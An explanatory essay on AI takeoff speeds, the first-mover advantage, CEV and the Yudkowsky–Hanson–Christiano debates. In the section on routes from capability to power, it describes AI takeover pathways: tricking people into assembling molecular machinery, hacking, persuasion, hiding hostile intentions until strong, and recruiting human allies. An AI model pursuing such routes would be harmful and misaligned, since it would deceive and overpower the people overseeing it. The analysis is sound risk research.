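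Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, the rest would create a heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person, choosing a dictator at random is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1% can therefore demand all the resources in the universe in return for not creating hell. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random-dictator fallback. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

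Programmers can choose a different fallback if they notice this mistake. If they miss it, CEV's ability to rewrite its own rules might not fix it, because the AI would use the same flawed bargaining to decide on the repair, and the 1% would have no reason to agree.

### Computing and checking the answer

Nobody knows how to program CEV. Yudkowsky described only the result the program should approximate. The AI would model each person's mind, add new knowledge, and predict what that person would think after a year of reflection or fifty years of growing up. He did not think the AI had to predict individuals precisely. It might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something, without knowing which people they were. That could be enough for what he called "emergency first aid".

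Predicting groups requires less detail, but it doesn't settle what to predict. A person who learns the same facts in a different order, or from a different teacher, may reach different conclusions, and according to Arbital, even "know more" seems to depend on values. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be a conscious person. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to avoid creating such models, but he worried that this limit would bias its predictions.

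The answer would also be hard to check. Yudkowsky was certain that even a good future would contain something that would horrify people today, just as interracial marriage would have disgusted most abolitionists in 1800, so a horrified Last Judge would struggle to tell a programming error from moral progress. Programmers who looked at the outcome would be tempted to replace it with one they preferred, but if nobody looked, a fatal error could go unnoticed.

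### A goal for the second AI

Yudkowsky came to regard CEV as a poor target for a first AI. Arbital recommends starting with a *Task AGI*, a system with broad abilities that carries out limited tasks. An AI following CEV would have to pursue an open-ended mission on its own. It would probably need a reliable way of learning goals, and then the ability to understand instructions as people mean them, before anyone could explain that mission to it. According to Arbital, anyone would be unlikely to get all this right on the first try. If AI with broadly human abilities is at most twenty years away, its makers should use a Task AGI for a *pivotal act*, a relatively simple step that removes the immediate danger. They could all agree in advance to attempt CEV next.

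Under this plan, the first AI no longer needs a complete account of what humanity wants. But the people who control it may hold a decisive advantage until the second AI is ready, and CEV protects everyone else only if those people keep their promise to build the second AI. Arbital suggests arranging commitments or checks and balances beforehand but does not specify any.

### What developers write down now

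Today's developers write guidelines for models that people can still correct. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), largely written by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out values for Claude but generally gives priority to not undermining human oversight "during the current phase of development". Anthropic's reason is that a model may have harmful values, know too little, or lack the wisdom to act well on good values. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that allows the model to help users reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide as their actual decision. Under this rule, the model should tell Fred that the diamond is in box B, but let him choose box A if he still insists. OpenAI's reason is that a model undermines human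 agency if it privately decides what people "really" want or what future society should choose. This reason would apply even to a model that predicted everyone's wishes perfectly, while Anthropic's would lose force if people could verify that a model's values and judgment were good. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

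## The argument that the first self-improving AI would win

Both of Yudkowsky's designs matter most in a world where a single AI settles the future. He explained why he expected such a world in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He described a *first-mover effect*, in which the outcome for everyone depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first passes some threshold of intelligence. For this to hold, the first AI past the threshold must be able to wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and to prevent later hostile AIs or otherwise protect people from them if it is Friendly.

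If an AI could destroy humanity but no AI could stop people from building more, a Friendly first AI would only delay the disaster. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. If the first AI could not do catastrophic damage, researchers could learn from its mistakes, and a majority of Friendly AIs might restrain a few bad ones.

He gives three examples of a first mover. One AI might reach superintelligence within weeks, before any other project's self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. In a closer race, an AI might build fast molecular machinery six hours before its rival and use it to disable the rival's research. Or an AI might take over something that only one AI can have, such as most of the computers on the internet. The second example shows that a first mover might not need a large lead in intelligence, if the machinery works as quickly as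 he imagines.

### A pile that passes one

Many people doubted that AI could improve suddenly, because AI research had been slow. Yudkowsky answered with the history of nuclear fission. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Fermi's team built its pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago. Each new layer raised the multiplication factor *k*, while control rods lowered it. Each time the team pulled the last rod out further, the radiation rose and then leveled off. When they pulled it out another twelve inches, *k* passed 1, and the radiation kept climbing until Fermi stopped the reaction 28 minutes later.

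A small change in *k* had a large effect because neutrons multiply over many generations. If *k* is 0.9994, one neutron leads to 0.9994 neutrons in the next generation, 0.9994² in the one after that, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,670 neutrons, as the reaction dies out. If *k* is 1.0006, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky argued that AI researchers could make slow, steady progress and still see a sudden change once the average self-improvement led to 1.0006 further ones instead of 0.9994. He also warned against predicting the speed of a self-improving AI from the speed of AI research, since physicists took years to build the pile but the reaction then ran at the speed of neutrons.

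The comparison with a nuclear pile shows how a threshold could produce a sudden change, but it isn't evidence that AI has such a threshold. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he didn't intend it as an argument by analogy. The comparison also doesn't show why a head start would grow. If a second, identical pile started two minutes after the first, and both doubled their output every two minutes, the first would always have exactly twice the output of the second.

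This is because *k* depends on the uranium and the rods, and more neutrons do not raise it. In a self-improving AI, the intelligence that grows also does the improving. A closer parallel would be a pile whose *k* rises with its output. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical, unknown effect that appears only at high intensity and raises *k* from 1.0006 to 1.02 before anyone can react. Fermi's pile had no such effect, and he ran it at low intensity.

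Yudkowsky drew part of his evidence for a threshold from human evolution. Natural selection worked on hominid brains fairly steadily for millions of years, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. But within a few tens of thousands of years, humans went from living in caves to building skyscrapers. This is some evidence that steady progress in brains can bring a jump in what they accomplish. It is weaker evidence about self-improvement, because early humans could not redesign their own brains.

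He was also unsure where the threshold lies. Good had assumed that the explosion would start with a machine that surpasses people at everything, and Yudkowsky thought this was far more than necessary. An AI that was worse at programming than a computer scientist could still try many more changes and use each gain immediately in its next search. At the low end, repeatedly running a code-optimizing program on itself has never started an explosion. At the high end, he thought that many fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, all working on AI, would start one if anything could. His median guess was somewhere in between, and he said it rested mostly on ignorance.

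### Effort divided by difficulty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expresses the speed of a takeoff as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort, weighted by quality, that people and machines put into improving the system. *Recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement. If a team doubles its effort but each improvement becomes twice as hard, the system improves at the same rate as before. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, points out in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) that the equation is true by definition. The argument therefore depends on what happens to each quantity once AI reaches human level.

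Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making an AI more intelligent, might be low at that point. Researchers might find the last missing insight after everything else was ready. An AI that read as well as a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. If the program ran on an ordinary PC, its owners could give it thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars.

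One participant in the reading group asked why anyone would leave such easy gains unused until AI reached human level. An AI that can read quickly would probably have read most of the internet while it was still learning to read well. This objection has held up, since developers train large language models on huge amounts of text from the start and already use a lot of compute. An AI of this kind reaches human level after already using much of the easily available content and hardware that Bostrom described.

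His argument about optimization power does not depend on unused gains. At first, most of the effort to improve the AI comes from the project's staff and the rest of the world. The *crossover* is the point beyond which the AI contributes more than everyone else combined. Suppose people contribute 100 units of effort. If the AI contributes 20, doubling its contribution raises the total by only 17%. If it contributes 900, doubling its contribution raises the total by 90%. Well past the crossover, a gain in the AI's ability therefore raises total effort by almost the same proportion.

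Grace shows how far an ordinary company is from this point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only slightly sooner. Google would get a strong feedback effect only if its own products did most of its employees' work. Grace divided Bostrom's argument into ten steps and thought the most controversial was that the crossover is close to human level or that growth will be explosive even before it. She did not think the argument held as he presented it.

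### Takeoff length and the gap between projects

For one project to win, its takeoff has to be short compared with its lead. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technology races to see how long such leads last. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb about 49 months after the United States. The gap between the leader and its nearest rival was about 36 months for hydrogen bombs, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles, and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

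If a takeoff lasts hours or days, the first project will probably finish before the second begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. If it lasts months or years, either could happen. Bostrom gives an example in which the lead is shorter than the takeoff but may still be decisive. The leading project needs nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach strong superintelligence, and its rival is six months behind. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months away from the crossover.

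Six races between states are a small sample, and building missiles differs from writing software, so the gaps between AI developers are better evidence. Bostrom also expected rivals to copy the leader, which would shorten its lead. But he compared a rival that falls too far behind to a cyclist who has lost the shelter of the riders in front, because the rival may no longer understand the leader's methods well enough to use them.

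### When a head start grows

Whether a six-month lead becomes more or less important depends on how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. A simple equation for this is

d*I*/d*t* = *c*·*I*^*p*

where *I* is capability, *t* is time in months and *c* is a constant. If *p* is 0, capability has no effect on its own growth. If *p* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of growth, and if *p* is 2, it quadruples it. Suppose the rival follows exactly the same curve *L* months later, and compare the two by dividing the leader's capability by the rival's.

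If *p* is below 1, this ratio falls toward 1. With *p* = ½ and almost no capability at the start, capability grows with the square of time. A leader with a six-month head start is (12/6)² = 4 times as capable as its rival 12 months after the leader starts, but only (60/54)² = 1.23 times as capable after 60 months. The difference between them still increases, but it becomes small compared with either one's capability.

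If *p* equals 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant at e^(*cL*). For a given lead, faster growth makes this ratio larger. A six-month lead keeps the leader at twice its rival's capability if capability doubles every six months, and at 2⁶, or 64, times its rival's capability if it doubles every month.

If *p* is above 1, the ratio grows without limit, because each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity on a finite date. For *p* = 2, an AI with *m* months left before that date has capability 1/(*cm*). The rival has *m* + *L* months left on its own curve, so its capability is 1/(*c*(*m* + *L*)), and the ratio is (*m* + *L*)/*m*. With a six-month lead, the ratio is 1.25 when the leader has 24 months left, 2 when six months are left, and 7 when one month is left.

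Most of the advantage therefore appears at the end. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which the nearest rival is only seven days behind, but the gap in capability becomes enormous during the last part of the takeoff. On the curve with *p* = 2, the leader would be twice as capable as this rival with seven days left, and eight times as capable with one day left. So a lead of a few days would matter only if growth kept accelerating almost to the end.

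Bostrom's numerical example, which reaches infinity after 18 months, approaches *p* = 2 once the AI does nearly all the work. It assumes, based on the history of chips and software, that roughly constant effort would double capability every 18 months. But effort on chips was far from constant. By Thorstad's figures, research productivity fell eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, or about 13% per doubling. If a chip's capability could supply all the research effort, each doubling would double the effort but make it 13% less productive. That corresponds to a *p* of about 1.8, so diminishing returns on this scale would not prevent an explosion.

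The assumption that effort grows in proportion to capability is more doubtful. If an AI makes researchers twice as fast but they still have to wait for experiments and new chips, research will speed up by less than a factor of two, and *p* could fall below 1. Growth models of AI software are attempts to estimate from data whether *p* is above or below 1.

No real system can grow to infinity, so the lead will eventually shrink if the rival keeps improving. Suppose growth stops at some physical limit when the leader is one month from the point where its curve would reach infinity. The leader is then seven times as capable as the rival. Three months later it is four times as capable, and after another three months the rival reaches the same limit. On these assumptions, a growing head start gives the leader a few months to secure a permanent advantage.

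### Routes from capability to power

To secure such an advantage, an AI must turn its capability into control over people and physical things. Yudkowsky calculated that a mind could in principle run a million times as fast as a human brain, so that a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. A mind this fast would look for quick ways to act in the world, and his chapter describes the fastest one he could imagine.

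In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI would first work out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes. It would then email DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pay or trick somebody into mixing the resulting vials. The proteins would form a crude molecular machine that could take instructions, perhaps from a speaker attached to the beaker. That machine would build better machines, until the AI could manufacture almost anything atom by atom. Yudkowsky imagined this might take about a week. He admitted this was only one route he had thought of, and expected something smarter to find a better one.

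The route requires few materials, but it leaves little time for experiments. Some of the laboratories he had in mind advertised a turnaround of 72 hours. In one week, the AI could do about 19,000 years of thinking but receive only two rounds of results, so it would have to get nearly everything right from theory. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction, which is part of the first step, but this did not lead to molecular factories.

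Bostrom considers hacking, persuading people, making money and developing new weapons as other routes to a decisive advantage. He expects a hostile AI to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act openly. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale asks what materials each route requires, how long the attacker must control the AI, and how defenders could respond. A cyberattack needs only a computer, a biological weapon needs a laboratory, and a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium. A swarm of armed drones would need factories, which other countries might notice. Pimpale expects the first workable route to use something already foreseeable, such as drones, because a leader with rivals close behind would not want to wait for more exotic technology.

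An AI could also try to become richer than everyone else. In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano wrote that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times as productive, and would have only a modest fraction of the world's output if it became 10,000 times as productive. The starting size matters as much as the gain, since a project with a budget of 100 billion dollars could reach the same fraction by becoming 100 times as productive.

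Another participant objected that a project does not have to outproduce the world, because it could overpower the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano thought it more likely that others would seize a dominant company's assets by force, since AI looked better suited to production than to war. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it came as a surprise. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

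Such wealth would not automatically bring military power either. *Decisive Economic Advantage* models how income gaps between two blocs develop and explicitly excludes military and geopolitical power from its results.

### Why a large ratio may not be enough

While only the United States had atomic bombs, the ratio between the American and Soviet arsenals was infinite. Some in the American military favored attacking before the monopoly ended, but President Eisenhower later said of such a war, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." One participant in Grace's discussion doubted that an early attack would have worked, because the Soviet Union had recovered after Germany took much of its territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to losing a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational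 Awareness* essays, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, but the history of the American monopoly makes that comparison less encouraging for the first mover than it sounds.

Nuclear weapons now make a decisive advantage harder to gain, because a country can retaliate with a few surviving submarines even if its technology is far behind. According to Pimpale, a decisive advantage would therefore have to remove the victim's ability or willingness to strike back, or protect the attacker from the damage. An AI might do this by locating every submarine or building a very good missile defense. But a sevenfold lead in research ability may not be enough to do either within the few months the lead lasts. The attacker would also have to build the new weapon, fit it into its armed forces, and trust it to work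 the first time.

Small groups have sometimes won without anything like a sevenfold lead in total strength. The Spanish conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred soldiers each time. Several participants in Grace's discussion objected that the Spanish also had help from disease and from many local allies who wanted to be rid of their rulers. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions in which it advised one side. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who imagines AI fighting all of humanity at once. It also means the outcome would depend on divisions between people, which a ratio of capabilities does not measure.

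### From advantage to singleton

Even a leader that could dominate the world might choose not to. Bostrom considers why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to set up a world government by force. In 1946 it proposed to give up the monopoly to an international agency under the United Nations, and Stalin refused because the Soviet Union could easily be outvoted there. Imposing a world government by force would have meant an enormously destructive war.

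He gives several reasons why an AI might be less restrained. Most people would not bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might value resources without limit and take riskier bets. It might have no rule against certain kinds of action, and it could be more certain of the results of its actions. People who plan to seize power also have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 push out the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could push out the remaining 25, so each of them has some reason to keep to the old rules. A single AI would not have this problem. A large enough technological lead could also let the leader conquer with little loss, for instance by disarming every other country without killing anyone.

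These reasons apply only to an AI that has unlimited ambitions and acts as a single agent. An AI could instead have goals that a small amount of resources would satisfy. An AI that runs as thousands of copies is a single agent only if the copies have the same goals and can rely on each other. Yudkowsky himself describes an opposite extreme, in which large AIs have to split into parts with their own local goals because the parts cannot communicate quickly enough.

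If people remain in charge of the AI, most human reasons for restraint still apply. Pimpale therefore counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder would plausibly be willing to use it. For example, a disease that killed 99% of humanity might be acceptable to a terrorist group, but not to a democracy.

Rivals may also act before the leader has its advantage. Bostrom expected governments to take over any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and thought powerful states might steal or destroy projects abroad. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, a race to build it raises the risk of war between great powers. A country that believes the first-mover argument has a strong reason to sabotage a project that is about to win, and the large data centers that AI companies now depend on are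 easy targets. But it has to learn of the takeoff in time to act, which it probably would if the takeoff lasted a year, though a weekend would leave it almost no time.

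## Hanson and Christiano against a sudden local takeoff

A small lead can decide the future only if the takeoff is short and rivals cannot copy the leader in time. Yudkowsky defended both assumptions in two long debates. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would bring extremely fast growth but that many projects would share it. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that weaker AI would transform the economy before powerful AI arrived, and he and Yudkowsky debated this online in 2021. Hanson mainly disputed that the takeoff would be local, while Christiano mainly disputed that it would be sudden, so evidence for one's position may not support the other's.

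### A company that improves its own tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the 2008 exchange. Hanson opened it with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools for improving other tools. Its staff plan to use each improved tool on the rest, keep the main improvements to themselves, and come out only when their costs are so low that they can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He then asked why the same plan should be more believable when a small team of AIs carries it out.

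The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer scientist who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have changed this outcome, because a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

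Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. A better mouse helps a programmer but does not improve the programmer's brain, which does most of the designing of the next tool. An AI that rewrites its own design improves the part that does the designing. Yudkowsky called this *recursivity*, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and thought it explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson did not see why AIs would build on their own gains any more than teams of people with tools do.

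AI companies are now closer to UberTool than Engelbart was, because their models write much of the code for later models. But they sell access to their models, which UberTool's plan ruled out.

### Firms and species

Hanson's main evidence came from economic history. By his estimates, human output doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore became about 250 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. If AI brought a change of similar size, the world economy would double in three weeks to three months. Hanson therefore also expected explosive growth, but he did not expect a single project to control it.

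No single tribe or factory owner took over the world through farming or industry, because others could copy them. But the form of life shared by all living things today seems to have wiped out every alternative. Hanson thought that information had come to leak more easily since then, partly because competitors share more standards and can understand what they see each other do.

Hanson listed other things that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. One is whether a design is "lumpy", meaning that its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose every team has an even chance of getting each choice right. If there are four equally important choices, a team's score will typically be about 50% above or below the average, compared with 5% if there are 400. He thought intelligence was an accumulation of many pieces of knowledge, so no team could leap ahead by finding one brilliant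 architecture.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list, but he thought farming and industry were the wrong precedents. He preferred the first replicating life and the human brain, because in both cases the winner took over. Even in those cases, though, better brains did not make evolution work better, and people could not redesign their own brains. He therefore expected growth rates from earlier periods to be a poor guide to an AI that uses its thinking to improve how it thinks.

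Both kinds of precedent are real, but they differ in whether the losers could copy the winners. Chimpanzees could not acquire human genes, but a weaver could buy or imitate a better loom. The debate therefore depends heavily on whether rival AI projects are more like species or firms. We can settle that by looking at how engineers build AI, but not by looking at history.

### What the two men predicted in 2008

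Yudkowsky predicted that one AI would improve over weeks or hours until it was far smarter than anything else. It could then quickly produce technology that would take people decades to develop. Hanson predicted that AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy would improve together, with none of them able to do all the work alone. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, though neither was confident about the decade.

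Nobody can score these main predictions yet. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches the roughly 700 pages of the debate for smaller predictions that the next 15 years tested. The five clearest were about the following questions.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
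| Will AI or software copies of human brains come first? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, though both were very unsure |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help others? | Not much | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Does progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power, along with accumulated knowledge | Hanson |

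The reviewer concluded that Hanson "probably does a little better", but thought a different weighting could produce anything from a tie to a clear win for him.

The two questions about sharing bear most directly on a local takeoff. In 2008, Yudkowsky looked at the great variety of AI designs and could not imagine two of them trading knowledge. He thought that even two AIs with the same design, if they separately learned what an apple is, would in effect write their thoughts in different languages. Hanson thought the variety was a sign of a young technology, like the steam-powered cars that preceded the standard car. Designs have since converged, mostly on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. An engineer can now connect a language model to image data without enormous difficulty. If two image generators share an architecture and training data, the engineer can even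 average their weights to get a working blend.

This shows that a rival could use the leader's improvements once it had learned about them, but not that it would learn about them soon enough. Companies can keep their best methods secret even when their designs are compatible, so Hanson's success here weakens the case for a local takeoff without ruling one out.

The computing power a takeoff needs determines where it could happen. Yudkowsky thought that a desktop computer from 2008, and possibly one from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person. An AI in a basement might then need only better algorithms to surpass everyone. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, did this with graphics chips, which made it possible to train a much larger network in a week. Over the next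 eight years, the compute used in training runs doubled about every six months. A project that needs more hardware has to buy, build or steal it, which takes time and attracts attention.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described today's language models, which learn from human writing in training runs that can cost many millions of dollars. Hanson was right that AI would need a vast store of knowledge, but he admired Cyc, whose staff typed that knowledge in. Yudkowsky correctly argued that Cyc's entries did not amount to understanding, though he greatly underestimated the data and hardware a general learning method would need.

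Others have judged the debate differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* counts the lack of progress on copying brains more heavily against Hanson and considers his position less relevant than it was in 2008. Yudkowsky himself claimed in 2017 that events were supporting his view. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of Go and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. This was a good example of a simple architecture beating accumulated human knowledge, but Go has exact rules and allows unlimited practice games. The general systems that followed relied heavily on human knowledge.

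None of the five questions in the table tests recursivity, the property Yudkowsky emphasized most. A reviewer could hardly have scored it at the time, because AI was doing very little AI research.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and his case did not depend on Cyc or copies of brains. *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

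Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, which is fast by ordinary standards. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of economic output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the second about 600, and later ones 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The trend then stalled, and the latest doublings have taken 20 years or more. Growth had mostly accelerated in stages, and Christiano expected it to pass through intermediate stages again.

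Kokotajlo looked for historical cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. The nearest candidate is the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled after failing to double in the previous 1,200 years. This case fails to qualify only because output had already doubled over an earlier 1,200-year period and then declined. The result supports Christiano only weakly, because economic estimates for those centuries are rough and a plague or war can produce the same pattern as a new technology.

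### Whether a cruder version comes first

Christiano's basic argument in *Arguments about fast takeoff* is that "it's easier to build a crappier version of something", and that a cruder version of powerful AI would have almost as much impact. If both are true, somebody will build the cruder version earlier and use it widely. By the time anyone has an AI that could have dominated the world of 2018, there will already be many slightly weaker AIs, and their owners will be much richer.

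Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the chimpanzee, a cruder version of a person whose brain differs only slightly from ours. A country of chimpanzees would still have a much smaller economy than a country of people. Christiano gave this some weight, but he argued that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees good at science or useful to an employer. AI developers do try to make each model useful, so a model somewhat below human level should be worth much more than a chimpanzee. This has turned out to be true of language models, which people paid for long before the models could do most jobs.

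Some important abilities may have no useful cruder version. There may be a threshold, like the point at which the chain reaction in Fermi's pile sustained itself, and an AI that can almost carry out research without people may still need a person to step in every few hours. Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his argument and asked for evidence that AI would be another, but the comparison with the pile provides none.

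In 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed even about the word "slow". Christiano held that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has to have large effects before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect those effects to come later. Both claims can be true, because Yudkowsky was measuring from the present and Christiano relative to the arrival of superintelligence.

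Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed more clearly about the final years. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* reports that Christiano expected investment and ability to increase continuously, with economic output growing wildly for a few years before AI reaches human level. Yudkowsky expected a sudden phase change. He also thought that regulation and other obstacles would keep early AI from adding much to the economy, so output might look almost normal until very late.

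Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, because both expected the next few years to look fairly similar. The one question they found was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only modest evidence for his view over Christiano's, because he had considered it only about twice as likely.

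### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, studied how common sudden progress is. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. The researchers measured each jump by how many years it put a trend ahead of its previous rate of progress. If a figure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

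The researchers found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress, 39 of which exceeded a century. Many came from trends too irregular to show what the next point should have been. Only 14 of the 39 were clear breaks from a well-defined trend, and ten events accounted for all 14. Of the trends studied, 32% had at least one such break. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to jump, so they treat that share as a rough upper limit for technology in general.

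In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) describes the ten events, which include an Egyptian pyramid, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first nuclear weapons. Ordinary explosives had improved about fourfold, weight for weight, in a thousand years. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons were over 2,000 times as powerful as the best ordinary explosives. Grace points out that these weapons relied on a newly discovered source of energy, had enormous funding and needed a critical mass of material.

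The Atlantic flight is a useful case because aircraft improved gradually. According to Grace, the Wright brothers' airplane of 1903 was already about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Speed and range kept increasing until, in 1919, an airplane crossed the roughly 1,600 miles between the continents about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Atlantic crossing times therefore improved by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate in one jump, which someone following aircraft could have predicted. An AI that gradually becomes better at research could cause a similar jump in the speed of research when it no longer has to wait for people.

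Other results support Christiano's view. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. Six trends measured how well a product did its overall job, and they had only two jumps in total, neither larger than a century of progress. Engineers can improve one feature a lot if they sacrifice others. The *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years. AI is more like the six trends in overall performance to the extent that developers want it to be generally useful.

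AI Impacts also found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in chess programs between 1984 and 2018, or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared. The AlexNet result is less informative because the earlier trend was based on only two years of competition results.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend a researcher compares it with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that British warships had been following. Even a very large step can fit the existing trend if that trend is steep enough.

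### Why gradual progress can still be quick

Progress is *continuous* if each step is small compared with what came just before, and *slow* if the whole process takes a long time. People often confuse the two. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest. Every point on it is only slightly lower than the point a millimeter away, but nobody would want to ski down it. Suppose an AI's capability doubles every month. Each week's version is only about 17% better than the last, but after a year the AI is 4,096 times as capable as it was at the start.

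The researcher Tom Davidson modeled a continuous takeoff of this kind, which would not require a sudden breakthrough. He estimated that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

Even Christiano's test can mislead, because it measures output rather than technology. A commenter on *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers an economy in which AI can replace people completely and AI output triples every year. Suppose people produce 100 units. World output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100 units to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from about one unit to 100, which raised the total from 101 to 200. With a little growth in human output, that is a full doubling in four years,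 so the takeoff barely counts as slow.

If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 12.5 units to 125, raising the total from 112.5 to 225. In the previous four years, AI had raised the total only from 100 to 112.5, so this takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew smoothly throughout.

Gradual progress is therefore much less safe than it seems. It gives people warning only if it is slow enough for them to react, and a project can dominate without a sudden jump if a modest lead gives it a large enough advantage. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo noted that even Christiano's continuous takeoff implies much faster change than any mainstream view does. He expected settling Christiano's dispute with Yudkowsky to make relatively little difference to safety work.

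### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano now thinks the takeoff could be very short. He told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Many AI systems in several companies could bring this about together, without any one of them leaving the others behind, so the danger would remain even if Hanson is right about local takeoff.

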